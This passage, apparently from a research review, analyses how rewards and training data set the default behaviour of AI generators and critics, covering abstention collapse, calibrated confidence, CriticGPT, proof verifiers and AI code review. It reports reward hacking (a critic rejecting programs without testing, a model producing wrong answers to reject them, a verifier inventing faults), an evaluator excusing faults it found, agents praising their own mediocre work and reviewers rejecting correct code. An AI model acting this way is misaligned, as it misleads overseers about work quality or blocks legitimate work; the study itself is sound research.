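A generator that almost always abstains rarely starts answering again by chance. If it answers 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight samples contain no answer. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried, and with the smallest batch the model soon abstained every time.

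One might expect the usual penalty for moving away from the original model (the KL penalty) to pull the generator back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let P be the probability that the generator answers, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their original value, q the probability that an answer is right, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The two forces on v are

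reward: P(1 − P) × [q − λ(1 − q)], and KL penalty: −β × P(1 − P) × (v − v₀).

Both contain the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the generator answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries, so the pull towards answering fades along with the reward's effect. The average training reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which makes the reward curve look like progress.

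In their analysis, a generator collapses only if answering everything would lose points on average, questions share parameters in a particular way, and the generator can abstain. The medical-question results fit the first condition. The Granite model was right 46.8% of the time without the option to abstain, so answering everything would have earned about −0.06, less than an abstention earned in the two runs where it mostly stopped answering. Qwen3 was right 67.5% of the time and would have earned +0.35 by answering everything, more than any of the rewards for abstaining, and it never collapsed. But the first condition isn't enough by itself. In the mathematics experiment with λ = 10, answering everything would have lost points even at the λ = 0 model's accuracy, yet the λ = 10 model still answered about two-thirds of the questions.

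Che and colleagues also produced the collapse deliberately, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 questions it knew well. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The abstention had spread from the hard questions to the easy ones, since the model kept answering the easy ones in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard ones.

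A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers built the training mixtures to meet their conditions and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word, so the experiments do not show how often collapse happens in ordinary training.

GRPO causes a further problem when answers are rare. If one response in a group of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer a score of −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer scores +2.65, so the generator learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, even if the developer chose λ = 9 to require 90% confidence.

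### Ways to keep the generator answering

Discarding groups in which every response abstains and sampling new ones does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that each training step then has a larger effect but needs proportionally more samples, so the reward's expected effect per sampled response stays the same.

Gao and colleagues instead made the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. Abstentions earn −1 if at least one response is correct and +1 if none is. Wrong answers always earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward so that the model keeps trying to answer. The second stage uses the new reward for all the data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

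| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Group-dependent reward, two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

The new method gave more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. Its advantage is small at λ = 1 and disappears above λ = 1.5. One weakness is that a lucky guess makes a question count as known. If one response in eight is correct, abstaining earns the same −1 as a wrong answer, even though the generator usually gets that question wrong.

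The mixture in the first stage also matters, because the wrong one can cause the opposite of the abstention trap. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining. It never started again in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The generator must always answer and report its confidence, and a separate rule withholds low-confidence answers during use. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model states in text.

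### Rewarding honest confidence

Training a generator to report its confidence requires a reward that favours honest reports. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, a common example, gives a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the generator says 70%, 0.25 if it says 50% and 0.30 if it says 100%.

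The Brier score alone would teach bad habits, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)².

If the generator reports its true probability p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so its best choice is always its most likely answer. Not every proper rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, more than the average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right.

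The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had too little information to answer.

| Reward | Right, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Right, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
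| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Calibration improved on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the calibration error halved but was still 21 points, so a threshold applied to the stated confidence would often be wrong. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because with equal weights a generator that reports 0% confidence gains nothing from a small improvement in accuracy.

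### Training to a stated target

Another approach puts the required confidence t in the prompt and lets the generator decide whether to answer. A wrong answer is penalized by t/(1 − t), as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal. An earlier attempt to train one model this way failed to make its behavior depend on t. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Most groups contained only one or two different reward values, and in a group with two, the division removes any effect of the penalty's size.

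They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but then a few questions with high targets could dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a 90% target and 99 at a 99% target. They therefore gradually scaled the rewards down for high targets, until a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the target. Both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same.

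With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still about nine points below the 90% target.

Rewarding stated confidence is equivalent to rewarding good decisions at every target at once. Suppose a generator states confidence q and answers at every target t below q, earning a − t each time. Integrating over the targets from 0 to q gives aq − q²/2, and doubling that gives 2aq − q², which is Damani and colleagues' reward.

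He and colleagues compared the two methods on eight benchmarks. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the target, and the score uses the rewards 1 − t, −t and 0.

| Model size and method | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, stated confidence | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4B, explicit target | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30B, stated confidence | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| 30B, explicit target | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

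Neither method is better at both sizes. The 9.0 is also suspicious, because it is exactly what would result if the smaller model never claimed 90% confidence and the calculation treated "no answers" as 0% accuracy. Stated confidence lets a developer choose the threshold afterwards, but the model that stated its confidence did so only in steps of 10%. The explicit-target model responded to finer changes and needed no separate rule to turn confidence into a decision.

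Both methods did badly on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger models fell short of the target by about 37 points on average and scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

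## How does the training of a critic set its default?

A critic that suspects a fault but cannot confirm it can report the fault or stay silent, much as a generator can answer or say "I don't know". Suppose training gives the critic a reward of b for each real fault it reports, a penalty of c for each false alarm and nothing for silence. As with abstention, reporting raises the expected reward only above a certain confidence, here c / (b + c). If false alarms carry no penalty, the critic gains by reporting every suspicion. If the penalty for a false alarm is nine times the reward for a real fault, it should report only faults that are more than 90% likely to be real. When a system accepts any work without a reported fault, raising this threshold shifts the default verdict from sceptical to permissive.

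Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, changed this threshold directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to criticise solutions to mathematics problems and end with a verdict. A correct verdict earned a reward of 0.7. In one variant, correctly accepting a solution earned 0.6 and correctly rejecting one earned 0.8, so the critic should accept a solution only if it is more than 57% confident that the solution is correct, instead of 50%. Swapping the two rewards lowers the threshold to 43%. The critics changed as expected. With the higher threshold, a larger share of the accepted solutions were correct, but the critic accepted fewer of the correct solutions. The lower threshold had the opposite effect.

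### When most of the training examples are faulty

A critic can also pick up a default from its training examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the generator's solutions were correct early in training and about 45% later. When most solutions are wrong, a critic that cannot tell whether a solution is right does best by rejecting it, even if correct acceptances and correct rejections earn the same reward. Selecting one right and one wrong solution per question removed this bias and raised the critic's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 74.9% to 78.6%.

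*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of the problem in the training of Arbiter, a critic for competitive programming. Arbiter can run code to test a program before judging it, and 85% of its training programs were faulty. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Arbiter also nearly stopped testing, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one. It had probably learned that rejecting programs without testing them was right most of the time.

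### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critic trained at scale, also learned mostly from faulty work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it from a GPT-4 model to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them.

The researchers needed faults with known descriptions, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

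The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code: three by AI models and one made from their own bug descriptions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique

- caught the inserted bug,
- missed any other clear and severe problem,
- contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint),
- contained an invented problem,
- was concise, and
- was good overall compared with the others.

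A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to score well on it. Nobody set an explicit penalty for false alarms. OpenAI told the contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, so the critic's threshold for flagging a problem depended on how the contractors balanced these qualities.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than the humans did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already found, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often.

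Humans invented the fewest problems and nitpicked the least. CriticGPT did much more of both, though less than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call its absolute rate "still quite high". In one published example, CriticGPT correctly identifies a security hole in a function that opens files, but also warns that opening a file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities.

Before the researchers added a search step, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT on ChatGPT's own bugs, with higher precision and lower recall, although training mostly on faulty code might be expected to make a critic report too much. The contractors' dislike of false alarms may have outweighed the effect of the faulty examples. CriticGPT had also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and it had less training than the production version of ChatGPT. Compared with a ChatGPT version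 trained for a similar time, it had both higher precision and higher recall.

### Trading bugs caught against bugs invented

The search step let the researchers change this balance without retraining the critic. It works as follows:

1. The software makes the critic start a comment by quoting part of the answer, and samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
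3. The software removes the ending of each and makes the critic start another comment, again with four continuations.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the software picks the one with the highest value of reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages.

The number m is a bonus for each extra comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. The longer one wins only if m is above 0.2. With the four values the researchers tried, CriticGPT's critiques had about two, three, four or five comments, depending on the value. At larger values, CriticGPT caught more real problems but also reported more false ones.

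Teams of a human and CriticGPT did better than any of these settings. The contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but had fewer invented problems and nitpicks, so the humans mainly acted as a check on false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented problem, so this check was imperfect.

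McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of precision and recall would be best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a separate generator for each balance, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings and so to a better generator. They warn that critics could also introduce consistent biases into the ratings, which might make the generator worse.

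Two further experiments give mixed support for the assumption. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the critic flagging worse answers, and some from its comments influencing the raters. In the second, contractors had to pick the correct program from a pair on hard competition problems, and an early critic did not significantly help them. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment.

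### Changing the balance in a proof checker

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of each training choice more clearly. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs and, after each change in training, measured how often the model accepted valid proofs and rejected invalid ones. The table adds Youden's J, calculated from those two rates.

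| Version of the checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Reward for sound reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| Accept only if all eight checks accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |

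The extra expert labels made the checker stricter but not better overall. They came mostly from difficult proofs with plausible errors, so the checker learned to reject more proofs, both valid and faulty. The researchers then had models repair some of the faulty proofs and used the successful repairs as valid examples. This restored the balance and produced the largest gain in J. The test contained only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the share of valid proofs accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, which is hard to explain as noise.

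Deng and colleagues instead changed the reward to stop Arbiter from rejecting programs without examining them. A correct rejection earned only 0.05 by itself, plus 0.15 if the critic supplied a valid test input and another 0.75 if the program failed on that input. A correct acceptance earned 1. Requiring evidence for rejections made Arbiter's default permissive, because a critic that has found no failing input can earn at most about 0.2 by rejecting, so it should accept any program with more than roughly a one-in-five chance of being correct.

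The researchers then tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance, which roughly doubles that threshold. On a set of 630 hard programs, of which 210 were correct, the published rates imply these counts:

| Penalty | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 of 210 | 46 of 420 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 132 of 210 | 31 of 420 | 0.55 |

The penalty prevented 15 false acceptances but caused 29 false rejections. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version, partly because a false rejection can discard a correct program when Arbiter chooses among several.

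A critic that supplies rewards for training may need a different balance between precision and recall. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes such a critic for agents that operate graphical interfaces, argues for giving up a little recall if that removes many false acceptances. The gain is largest early in training or on hard tasks, which agrees with the earlier result that precision matters more while the generator is weak. It also warns that very low recall would leave too few rewards to learn from.

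### Paying a critic for the revised answer

A critic's comments are only useful if they improve the work, so developers can also reward it according to what happens after the generator revises. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three such rewards on grade-school mathematics, using a generator whose weights stayed fixed:

- 1 if the revised answer was correct, and 0 otherwise.
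- The change in correctness, so +1 for a correction, −1 for spoiling a correct answer and 0 for no change.
- 1 for a correction, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

The first two made the critic too conservative, so it rarely spoiled correct answers but also fixed few wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but spoiled more correct ones.

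The rewards partly explain this. Suppose a revision is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. Under the first reward, the critic should ask for a revision when the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. The second reward gives the same threshold because it differs from the first only by subtracting the original answer's correctness, which the critic cannot change. Under the third, spoiling a correct answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, while fixing a wrong one raises it by 1, so the critic should ask for a revision even when the answer is up to 83% likely to be correct.

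Each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers, but worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded only correct verdicts. The second mainly rewarded correct revised answers, with a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for moving far from the first-stage model. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter generator solved 45.7% of the problems without a critic, 53.9% with the best critic trained only on revised answers, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the other critic.

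Other papers adjust the rewards for each outcome. *ReCrit* (2026) gives its largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and its largest penalty for making a correct answer wrong. The penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong is small, because a large one could teach the model to revise blindly. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, gives no reward for comments that bring no improvement, so the critic has no incentive to produce generic advice.

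*PaperCritic* (2026), a system that reviews research papers, rewards the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Scoring a critic by F1 also implies a threshold, although it looks neutral. If precision and recall count the same real faults, adding a doubtful comment raises F1 whenever the comment's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Weaker critics therefore have more incentive to report doubtful faults. A critic with an F1 of 0.4 gains by reporting any fault that is more than 20% likely to be real, while one with an F1 of 0.8 should require 40%.

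### Checking the critic's own claims

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues found that the rate at which 11 leading models rejected invalid proofs was 12 percentage points lower, on average, when only rejections with sound reasons were counted.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) added a second check to the training of its critic, a verifier that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds and scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training. At first, the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so it could invent a problem and still receive the full reward if its score was right.

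The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's existing reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so an analysis whose problems are all invented gets no reward. On separate proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

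The second check penalises only false alarms. Its instructions tell it to treat an analysis that reports no problems as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors, and leave missed problems to the score reward. Together, the two rewards change how sure the verifier must be. Suppose it suspects one minor error with probability p. If it reports the error and scores the proof 0.5, it earns 1 if the error is real and 0 if not. If it reports nothing and scores the proof 1, it earns 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if not. Reporting pays when

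p > 0.5p + (1 − p), which gives p > 2/3.

Without the second check, the threshold would be 1/2. For a fatal error, it is 1/2 with or without the check, because missing a fatal error earns nothing. The check therefore makes the verifier more cautious about reporting minor errors but not fatal ones.

The same models later replaced human labelling. The software collected many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported problems several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported problem held up, it received a 1. The software discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts, so the verifier was not trained on default labels for them.

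Arbiter has a more reliable check for its claims, because a program either fails on the test input or does not. It still reports faults that don't exist. Three programmers examined 400 of its diagnoses and judged 83% correct, but in 37 of them Arbiter reported a bug, without a working counterexample, in a program that had passed every official test.

### What a generator learns from a trained critic

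Very few of these experiments train a generator on the critic's verdicts and then measure the generator. McAleese, Xi, Kong, Deng and their colleagues did not. Arbiter's feedback improved other models' programs during revision. On the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's expected score to 385, compared with 335 when the model revised using the official judge's feedback. But the model's weights never changed, so this does not show what the model would learn from Arbiter's default.

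Shao and colleagues did train a generator against their verifier. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment separately:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The assessment score is high if the generator's own score matches the verifier's and any faults the generator reports are real. In the table, all reported faults are assumed to be real.

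| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator with a flawed proof earns more reward by admitting the flaw than by hiding it, and even more by fixing it. Admitting doubt doesn't reduce its reward for the proof itself. In the earlier model of bluffing, a generator had to give up its chance of a reward to express doubt, so it gained by bluffing even when it was probably wrong. Here it can submit its best attempt and still earn some reward for saying that the attempt probably fails.

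The reward for honesty still depends on the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76 instead of 1. The generator therefore learns to report the flaws that the verifier would find.

The trained generator could usefully judge its own work: when it wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the one it rated highest, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. For the hardest problems, the researchers ran up to 16 rounds of revision on a pool of proofs, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who marked the results found that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully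 solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

These results show that a generator can improve a great deal by training against a critic, but not which default is best, because Shao and colleagues did not compare generators trained with stricter and more lenient verifiers, or with and without the second check. The long search also contributed to the competition scores.

Yang and colleagues trained one model as both generator and critic. When they rewarded only its critiques of its own fresh answers, it began to write wrong answers and reject them all. They describe this as a deliberate shortcut, since a wrong answer is easy to produce and easy to judge. That reading is uncertain, because they updated the model only on its critiques and never directly rewarded a wrong answer. When they also rewarded correct answers, using a rule-based checker, the model solved 59.3% of the test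 problems on average, compared with 56.7% after training on answers alone.

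## What has AI code review shown about choosing a default?

In code review, a critic's default directly affects working programmers. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to shared code as a pull request, and reviewers comment on it before anyone merges it. If an AI reviewer doesn't comment, the change goes through unless someone else looks closely, so a reviewer that comments only when sure has a permissive default.

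### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

OpenAI trained a reviewer as part of its Codex coding models, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings with a high value of

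P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where C_saved is what a real finding saves, C_check is the cost of having a person check it, and C_false alarm is the damage done by a wrong one. If p is the probability that a finding is correct, posting it has a positive value when

p > (C_check + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10.

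| Finding | Time saved if it is real | Probability needed to post it |
|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 10 hours | 4% |
| Ordinary bug | 2 hours | 19% |
| Small flaw | 20 minutes | 83% |
| Typo in a comment | 5 minutes | Never worth posting |

The critic's threshold in the previous section had no term for the time a reader spends checking a finding, even a correct one. Because of that time, a true finding can still be a nuisance. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook. The table also suggests that one confidence cut-off for all findings would be a mistake. With these costs, the reviewer should report a security hole that is 10% likely to be real but not a small flaw that is 80% likely. The team does not publish values for the costs and calls its own balance "an opinionated guess".

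Developers can raise the models' precision and lower their recall by telling them to report only the most critical and certain problems, or do the opposite by telling them to share as many findings as possible. A project can store such instructions with its code, so a payment system and a research notebook can have different defaults.

Better evidence improved both precision and recall. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Most earlier tools received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Training for code review improved the results further. Letting the reviewer reason for longer mainly reduced false alarms, although that test counted only bugs that people had already confirmed.

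The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI watches this gap because the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so the generator might learn to write code that its reviewer passes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of pull request.

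The two percentages are a weak test of that, since a bug the reviewer misses produces no comment and affects neither figure. More direct evidence in the same post is less reassuring. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in OpenAI's human-written code than in its Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. The two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty.

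### Should training and deployment use different verifiers?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the verifier used to train a generator should be separate from the one that reviews code for people. In training, they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept an over-sensitive verifier. It can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer intended. A reviewer for people works on ambiguous code with incomplete specifications, and people lose trust in it when it raises false alarms. They warn that one verifier for both jobs could fail at both. A generator trained too heavily to satisfy that verifier may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

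The cost formula supports part of this. Nobody reads the comments during training, so the formula's term for checking them is zero, and the threshold for an ordinary bug in the example falls from 19% to 8%. A false alarm still does harm because a correct program loses its reward.

OpenAI asserts the rest without evidence. The post's measurements all concern reviewing: the tradeoff between precision and recall, people's ratings of the comments, and how often authors acted on them. OpenAI does not compare generators trained with more and less sensitive verifiers, and it gives no example of a generator that became too cautious.

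The experiments described earlier give the claim mixed support. In the arithmetic runs, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while systematic false acceptances led to plateaus or collapse, so over-sensitivity looks like the safer mistake in training. But false rejections also removed much of the training signal on hard mathematics questions, and a reward that rejected any unsupported sentence taught models to write shorter, less informative answers. A coding model might respond to an over-sensitive verifier by attempting smaller changes or adding needless safety checks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites an earlier study in which an AI evaluator was too strict because it demanded unnecessary error handling. A generator trained against that evaluator could learn to add such error handling.

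Using two verifiers would not prevent this, because the generator learns its habits from the training verifier even if users see a reviewer that flags less. A separate reviewer spares users the training verifier's false alarms. It can also serve as an independent check, since the generator was not trained to satisfy it. OpenAI monitors how well its reviewer grades Codex's output, but the reviewer is a less independent check when the same model wrote the code.

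### How often do AI reviewers reject correct code?

The case for a reviewer that raises fewer objections is stronger if AI models tend to reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that they often do, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, which reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. In one condition the models gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain it and propose a fix.

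| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed labels investigated | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected far fewer correct programs, although the rows cover somewhat different sets of programs. Many of their remaining rejections that were counted as false were actually right. One benchmark's test code defined its checks without running them, so any program that loaded passed. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 were ambiguous and 23 had no defect that Farrag could find. The last row may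 make the models look better than they are, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected.

The models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt, so asking for an explanation and a fix made them reject more correct code without catching noticeably more bugs. Even a low rate of rejecting correct code produces many false alarms when most code is correct. Among 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, models given the verdict-only prompt would flag about 9.9 buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones, so 75% of their rejections would be right. With the longer prompt, they would flag 5.3 correct programs, and 65% of their rejections would be right. The longer prompt also gives the developer a proposed fix, and 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

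Farrag also showed the models the results of running the examples in the requirement. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 points, or by 0.4 points with the corrected labels, a drop that could be due to chance. OpenAI's account might suggest a larger effect, but Farrag's models saw only a few fixed examples and could not choose their own tests to run. A reviewer also has much less to guess about a short program with a written requirement than about a change to a large codebase.

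### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

In 2026, an Anthropic engineer described the opposite problem in an account of a system that builds whole applications with Claude. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. The engineer separated the generator from the evaluator because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

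Separating the evaluator from the generator did not remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, then rationalised them as minor and approved the work. It had enough evidence, which a verifier usually lacks when it falls back on a default. The ambiguity was in how serious a fault had to be for the work to fail, and the evaluator resolved it in the generator's favour.

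The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. The engineer still found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

Two other measures left the evaluator less to decide. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished feature should do and how to test it. The agreement for one stage, a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The broader grades, such as functionality and code quality, each had a minimum, and a stage failed if any grade fell below its minimum.

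In one comparison, the engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls. The full system produced one with a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly. In a later run with a newer model, the evaluator found that a recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

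This is one engineer's judgment of a handful of runs. The full system also had a planner and a much larger budget, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a stricter evaluator. Nobody trained any weights; the generator revised its work after reading the feedback. It could also read the grading criteria in its prompt, whereas a generator in training has to infer them from its rewards. Even so, the criteria had side effects in the engineer's design experiments, where the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the results towards a similar look.

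### How often developers act on AI comments

Several research groups have measured what happens to AI review comments in real projects, but they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments on Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if a project member had marked its thread resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments that had received a reply, all made by the tool CodeRabbit, and used an AI model to classify the replies.

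*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked only at comments that proposed specific code, and counted a proposal as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to judge whether later edits addressed each comment. The tools it studied used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

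| Reviewer | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Thread marked as resolved | 72.9% | Not measured |
| Cursor | Thread marked as resolved | 67.2% | Not measured |
| Codex | Thread marked as resolved | 54.8% | Not measured |
| Codex, inside OpenAI | Author changed the code | 52.7% | Not measured |
| CodeRabbit | Reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | Not measured |
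| 16 AI reviewers | Merged code moved towards the proposal | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Four older tools | Later edits addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |

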